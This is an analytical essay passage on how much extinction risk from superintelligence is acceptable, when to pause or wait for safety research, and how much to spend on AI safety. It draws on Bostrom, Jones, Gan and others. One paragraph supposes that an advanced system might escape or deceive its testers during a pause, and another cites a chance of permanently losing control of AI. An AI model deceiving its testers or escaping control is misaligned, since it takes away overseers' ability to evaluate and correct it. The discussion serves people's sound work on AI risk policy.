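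The same reasoning greatly reduces the 90% cutoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger will end after this century even without AI, and a 90% chance that it will last forever. With the table's figures, the future is worth about 931 centuries without AI and 1,105 with it, so the cutoff is 16%. If the chance that the danger will end is 1%, the cutoff is 53%. An impartial evaluator needs to be almost certain that the danger is permanent before accepting a risk close to 90%.

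But AI might end the danger. Thorstad mentions the possibility that superintelligence could put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, but sets it aside as too difficult for the paper. If the risk would otherwise stay at 8% a century forever and AI would cut it to 0.01%, the cutoff would be 99.9%. The disagreement is then about whether people could reach a safe future without superintelligence. The impartial view strongly favors caution if they probably could, but it favors an enormous gamble if they almost certainly could not and the only choice is between deploying the AI now and never deploying it.

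### People who are not yet born

A strict person-affecting view, which counts only people alive at the time of evaluation, gives inconsistent results for a launch that is still some years away. More than 100 million people are born every year, so if AI killed everyone ten years from now, about a billion of its victims would be children who don't exist today. An evaluator with this view would ignore their deaths now but count them when the launch came.

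In 2003, Bostrom used a wider definition that also includes people who will come to exist, so those children would count as victims. But he pointed out that almost any important decision changes who is born, because different couples meet and different sperm fertilize different eggs. Nearly all the people born after a successful launch would be different from those born without one, so neither path would make them better or worse off.

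A person-affecting view can leave out harms to future people as well as benefits. If AI led to billions of people living in misery, a person-affecting evaluator would have no reason to avoid that outcome for their sake, unless those people would have existed anyway. Many people who see no need to create happy lives would still want to prevent miserable ones, and would give this kind of AI failure more weight than it receives in the person-affecting cutoffs.

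A person-affecting view can still treat extinction as worse than the loss of existing people's remaining years because, as Bostrom notes, extinction could also make past or present lives worse. But this additional harm depends on how much existing people care about what outlasts them, so it is much smaller than the value an impartial evaluator would give to a million more years of human history.

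### Giving future people some weight

Most people probably care about future generations, but not enough to count every possible future person as much as someone already alive. Giving future people even a small weight can change the decision about whether to slow AI.

For illustration, assume that successful AI would give existing people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, as in Bostrom's go/no-go model, but would do nothing for future generations. Assume also that humanity would last a million years at its present size without AI, that there are no other dangers, and that the extra years of life don't reduce the number of later births.

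| Weight on a year of a future person's life | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

An evaluator who gave a future person's life only 1% of the weight of a present person's would reject any risk above 12%, because there would be so many future people. These cutoffs depend on how long humanity would last without AI. If it would last only 10,000 years, a 1% weight would leave the cutoff at 91%.

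The bottom row is hard to accept for the opposite reason. An evaluator who gave everyone full weight would reject an AI with a risk of 0.2%, even though it had a 99.8% chance of giving every living person another 1,400 years.

Another way to avoid such extremes is to put a ceiling on the value of humanity's whole future. Each additional century would then add less than the one before, as each additional dollar does for a person with bounded utility. Suppose the value of an additional year falls at a constant yearly rate f. If other dangers are permanent and AI's only benefit is to reduce them from a yearly hazard of h to h′, the cutoff is

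a* = (h − h′)/(f + h).

This is the same formula as for an evaluator who counts only people now alive, with f in place of their death rate m. The table again uses risks of 8% and 0.8% a century.

| Yearly fall in the value of another year | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (the death rate of people now alive) | 2.9% |
| 1% | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 81% |
| 0 (impartial, no ceiling) | 90% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the next 700 years would provide about half of the maximum value humanity's future could have. The cutoff is then 41% if the danger is permanent but about 7% if it ends after this century. So a ceiling on the future's value mostly affects cases where an impartial evaluator would take very large risks to lengthen it.

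In the two tables, more concern for the distant future lowers the acceptable risk when AI's main benefit is longer life for existing people, but raises it when the main benefit is permanent protection from other catastrophes.

Bostrom thinks that a view can give priority to safety without being fully utilitarian. It can discount the future somewhat, and it can allow that some of what is valuable, such as diversity, might increase only slowly as the population grows. It is enough for a significant part of the value to keep increasing with the number of good lives. This is plausible if the future may be extremely long, but a firm ceiling or a substantial discount rate would remove most of that value.

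### Priority for the worse off

Even among existing people, an evaluator may not want to count everyone's gains equally. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer version.

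Prioritarianism is separate from diminishing returns. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred-dollar bill might help that person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

People in poor countries are younger on average, which might give them more time to wait, but Bostrom argues that the age difference is too small to reverse the argument. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The age difference makes the gap in average remaining years much narrower, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

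It is less clear who is worse off when people differ in age. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child but has already had many more. Bostrom considers several ways to compare them:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get priority and the case for an early launch becomes stronger.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get priority, which favors a later launch.
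- If people with shorter total lives are worse off, the result depends on the country. In rich countries, Bostrom expects people around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. That again favors an early launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the answer unclear.

Bostrom rejects the second comparison with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a medicine that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived for less time. If anything, he thinks the 20-year-old might have the stronger claim, because they have fewer years left.

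A more serious objection is that Bostrom ranks people by how well off they would be without AI. If a launch failed, the worst-off people would instead be the children who died after only a few years of life. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to the people who end up worst off should be especially concerned about these children.

The choice between these methods can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that without AI, a 10-year-old would live to 80 and a 75-year-old would live to 85. Successful AI would give each of them 20 more years, and failure would kill both immediately. These figures and the weights in the table are illustrative.

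| How the evaluator combines their interests | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Counts every year equally | 33% |
| Gives the 75-year-old three times as much weight | 44% |
| Values each whole life by the square root of its length | 25% |

The second method follows Bostrom's argument and gives extra weight to the person with less time left. The third gives extra weight to additional years in a short life, so the worst result is the child's death at 10. Both give priority to the worse off, but the second raises the acceptable risk and the third lowers it.

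Poverty raises a similar difficulty. A poor person may have less comfort to lose than a rich one, but a poor child could still lose 60 years of life. Governments could also help many poor people sooner with money and existing medicines, which carry no risk of extinction.

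## Waiting and paying for safety instead of refusing

Most of the cutoffs so far assume that people must deploy superintelligence now or never. If research can make it safer, they can also wait. An evaluator who would accept a 20% risk of extinction rather than give up the technology forever might still prefer to wait a few years and face a 10% risk. Waiting another year then makes sense if it would lower the risk enough to justify the delay.

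Suppose safety research lowers the AI risk *a* at a yearly rate s, so that after t years the risk is e^(−st) times its present level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105.

### When to stop waiting

An impartial evaluator might care only about humanity's long-term survival and expect successful AI to end all other dangers. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

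e^(−ht) × (1 − a),

where h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about s × a. But it also brings a danger of about h × (1 − a), the chance that something else kills everyone before a launch that would have succeeded. The two are equal, and people should stop waiting, when

a = h / (h + s).

Bostrom mentions an earlier model with this structure and derives a similar rule for people who are already alive. For them, the main cost of waiting is that some will die before the launch. If a successful launch would lower the death rate from m to m′, they should stop waiting when

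a = (m − m′) / (m + s).

The illustrative table compares the two rules. It uses an 8% risk per century from other causes for the impartial view, and Bostrom's death rates for existing people (2.5% a year before a successful launch and about 0.07% after).

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when *a* reaches: impartial view | Launch when *a* reaches: existing people only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any risk below 100% | 97% |
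| 1% | 7.7% | 69% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

The top row shows the choice between now and never. Even modest safety progress greatly lowers the acceptable risk. With progress of 10% a year and a risk of 20% today, existing people should wait about eight months, but an impartial evaluator should wait about 31 years. The chance that another catastrophe would kill everyone in those 31 years is only about 2.5%.

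The option to wait lowers the impartial cutoff just as sharply. For an AI that would cut a permanent danger from 8% to 0.8% a century, the cutoff is 90% without waiting. If people could wait while the AI risk fell by 10% a year, they should launch only once that risk was down to about 0.7%.

Neither curvature nor giving extinction extra weight changes the impartial rule, because the rule already gives humanity its best chance of survival. But the rule assumes that research can keep lowering the risk forever. If research could never bring the risk below 5%, for example, an impartial evaluator should launch once the risk falls to about 5.7%, because further progress would be too slow to justify waiting.

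A government that cared mainly about its own country's survival would wait less. If it estimated a 1% yearly chance of the country's destruction, then under the same formula it would launch at a risk of 8.7%, about eleven times the impartial figure.

### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's formula gives these waits for people now alive:

| AI risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
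|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting achieves little if safety research progresses very slowly, unless the risk is extremely high, and people don't need to wait long if it progresses very fast. The longest waits come in between, and most are shorter than ten years. The model favors never launching only if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely lowers it.

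These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% yearly chance of death, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many deaths in the near future. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the population. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6%. Someone who started from a 20% risk should then wait roughly ten years rather than eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so waiting will become more harmful, but relatively few of them will die in the first few years.

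How much people lose by waiting also differs greatly. An 80-year-old with eight years left should stop waiting once the risk from launching falls to about 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so hurrying this year would not make them any safer. These figures are illustrative and assume safety progress of 10% a year.

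### Discounting and aversion to an early death

Discounting usually makes the best wait longer, because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. With safety progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which it is best to stop waiting from 19% to 15%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then 2.6 years instead of eight months.

The effect reverses if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life. If each year were twice as good, the stopping point would be 19% without discounting and 25% with a 3% discount rate.

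Even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, the stopping point never exceeds 34% with the same discount rate and safety progress. In Jones's choice between launching now and never launching, infinite utility justified any risk short of certain extinction. People who can wait should turn down most of those gambles, because they can probably have the same reward later at a lower risk.

Risk aversion over years of life also favors a longer wait. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after a successful launch. The row for η = 0.9 is illustrative.

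| Curvature over years of life (η) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 0.9 | 12 years | 14% |

Someone with η = 0.9 would refuse a 50% risk if the choice were now or never, but if they can wait, they launch after about 12 years. Risk aversion makes them more reluctant to die early, but they would also die if they waited forever, so risk aversion delays the launch without preventing it. Bostrom also tries a utility function in which people become more risk-averse as the possible gain grows. The results are broadly similar, although the waits can be much longer when the gain is very large.

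### When the benefit is faster growth

Houlden's extension of Jones also covers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk of running the AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the model, the economy grows by 30% a year while the AI runs.

The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause but later found an error in the code. With the error corrected, the calculation favors a pause in some cases.

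People with a high γ, who are the most risk-averse about consumption, gain the least from a safety pause because they wouldn't run the AI for long. In Jones's simpler model with the same 30% growth and 1% risk, someone with γ = 2 would stop after about five years, and someone with logarithmic utility after 80. A slightly lower yearly risk helps much more over 80 years than over five. So this result doesn't count against pausing before a single dangerous launch, where people face the whole risk at once, however little they want the extra consumption.

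### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A year of safety research may achieve more at some times than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that.

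If he is right, the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of them, developers should even build the system faster to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Bostrom also models tests that give developers evidence about the risk. In his example, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and developers test it each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

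The advice depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an advanced system is harmless while developers study it. If it could escape or deceive its testers, the pause itself would be dangerous and the tests would be less informative. The second is that developers will really pause once they have built such a system. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company that hurried, planning to pause later, might find that it couldn't, and would then have given up early safety research for nothing.

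### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be valuable even if it doesn't make an AI safer, because people may learn whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose a design has an 80% chance of being safe and doubling the value of the future, and a 20% chance of killing everyone. Launching it has an expected value of 1.6, compared with 1 for never launching. If a year of study would show whether the design was safe, people could launch it only if it was. That plan has an expected value of 1.8, or about 1.76 if the delay reduces the future's value by 2.5%.

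The same reasoning can favor gradual adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and finds that the best path is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Quartz explains that people can change course more easily before many industries depend on the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt it too quickly when they don't bear all the damage.

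The conclusion changes if people can learn about harms only by using the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this generally favors faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. The argument is stronger when people can reverse adoption, as they often could in these cases. It fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to use what they had learned. So it may be a good reason to deploy today's systems widely, but not to launch a superintelligence.

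*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the government about the danger, but it gains disproportionately from success or escapes some of the harm, so it is more willing to take risks than society is.

They prove that the best policy for the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and changes it as evidence arrives. If the company privately discovers a danger, it can go more slowly, which never leaves society worse off on average than following the cap exactly. If the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy, among policies with this guarantee, that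 the government would never have a reason to abandon.

A cap on scaling helps with the problem of unusually risk-tolerant leaders because the government doesn't have to know how risk-tolerant they are. But it does need to measure how far a company has scaled up and judge the danger well enough to choose a sensible cap. In the model, benefits and harms also continue from one period to the next, but a government that raised the cap too far and caused an extinction would have no later period in which to correct the mistake.

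### Promising both safety and speed

A government that limits the danger from AI will also face pressure to limit the delay, especially if a rival country might catch up. Gan asks when a government can promise to limit both, given that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

His scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. The government promises to keep the total danger below about 5% a month and not to delay any stage of development by more than a year.

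The final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so developers must halve the danger almost six times. If they spent all their computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. They have 30 months, but they also need to build the system. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

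Under one policy, developers spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow their original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so they can keep to the schedule with an eighth of their computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers receive no service from these computers for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

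This policy pauses at the beginning, whereas Bostrom would pause near the end. They disagree mainly about two of Gan's assumptions, that what researchers learn from early systems fully protects later ones and that advanced systems are dangerous even during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, cuts the risk to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research instead became three times as productive by the end, and researchers lost half of their earlier knowledge along the way, the best pause would begin after about nine months and leave a risk of 27%. Pausing at the start would still leave 30%, so the start date matters much less than whether developers pause at all.

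Gan acknowledges that these percentages depend on inputs that are made up or based on judgment. He argues more generally that a government can't guarantee both a low risk and a short delay without evidence that safety research works. If the research turns out to be weak, the government will have to accept either a higher risk or a longer delay.

### How much to spend

People can also spend money to try to make AI safer. Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over the next 10 to 20 years, the person should be willing to pay roughly 5% to 10% of their income each year. This estimate doesn't account for whether the spending would actually reduce the risk.

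Jones's main example assumes a 1% extinction risk, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. They should still spend 8.3% if the initial risk were 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

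Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. In 65% of the simulations, the best choice was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even though Jones counted only the lives of people alive today. The average was 8.1%. When he gave some weight to a future generation the size of the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

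In 33% of the simulations, people should spend nothing because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective, so the high average doesn't show that every safety program is worth funding. Jones also assumes how effective the money would be instead of estimating it from actual research. The field might have trouble using several percent of GDP well.

Jones fixes γ at 2 throughout. Changing it makes little difference if the value of a life stays at $10 million. In an illustrative recalculation of the main example, optimal spending is about 18% of GDP for γ = 1, 16% for γ = 2 and 14% for γ = 3. A higher γ slightly lowers optimal spending because each additional cut in consumption reduces welfare more. It doesn't affect whether people should spend anything at all, since the first dollar costs the same whatever γ is.

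The choice of γ matters more as people become richer. If consumption doubled, the share of income worth paying to avoid the same risk would more than double with γ = 2 but rise by only about a tenth with γ = 1. But the case for spending on safety today is much less sensitive to γ than the case for deploying AI, where raising γ from 1 to 3 lowered the acceptable risk from about 35% to 2%. People who disagree about whether to deploy AI can therefore still agree to spend money on making it safer.

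### How a pause could backfire

The timing models treat a pause as if someone could simply choose a date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could do harm beyond delaying the benefits.

During a pause, development might continue elsewhere, perhaps in secret, in military projects or in less cooperative countries. A leading company can partly avoid this by pausing only until a rival catches up, which nobody has to enforce. For a longer pause, rivals would have to agree and be able to check on one another. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centers were idle. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic also thinks a pause would require participation by the leading labs and credible evidence that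 they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubts the company really wants to slow down.

Another danger is that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, however, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because developers would later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance of catastrophe. The benefit of an early pause depends on Gan's assumption that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to adapt between advances, a sudden jump could be much worse.

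A government might also slow AI research without stopping it. In Gan's scenario, one such limit would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research had no effect, because people would spend longer with each dangerous system. Slowing down is useful mainly for the safety work it allows, so a pause that moves researchers and computers to that work is better than one that leaves them idle.

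A temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom points out that officials could decide "not today" each time the pause was due to end, particularly if they were neither old nor sick. Suppose a pause would lower the AI risk from 20% to 10%, and ignore deaths during the pause. If existing people valued only the long lives that a successful launch would bring, they should accept the pause as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 11%. An impartial evaluator who expected humanity to do well without superintelligence could accept a much higher chance. A fixed end date would help, but governments could extend it, and a pause that ended automatically might end before the AI was safe.

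A pause could also come too early. If nothing bad happened, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Tying the pause to AI capabilities would reduce this problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. Developers could still build weaker and more useful systems, but people would remain exposed to whatever dangers those systems already pose.

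### A short delay by one company

A pause by a single company may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose one company delays its next model by six weeks, but its rivals carry on and superintelligence arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have.

Such a delay would do very little harm to existing people. About 510,000 people, or 0.006% of the world's population, die in three days. Even someone who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible for the sake of longer life should therefore welcome the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. If it postponed a successful launch by the full six weeks, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.09 points. Both figures assume that a successful launch would give everyone the same long life.

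The short postponement would also limit the benefit, because everyone else would gain only three days to prepare for dangerous AI, even though the company would gain six weeks to work on its own model. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace of development in 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc slowdowns. He added that companies need to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.
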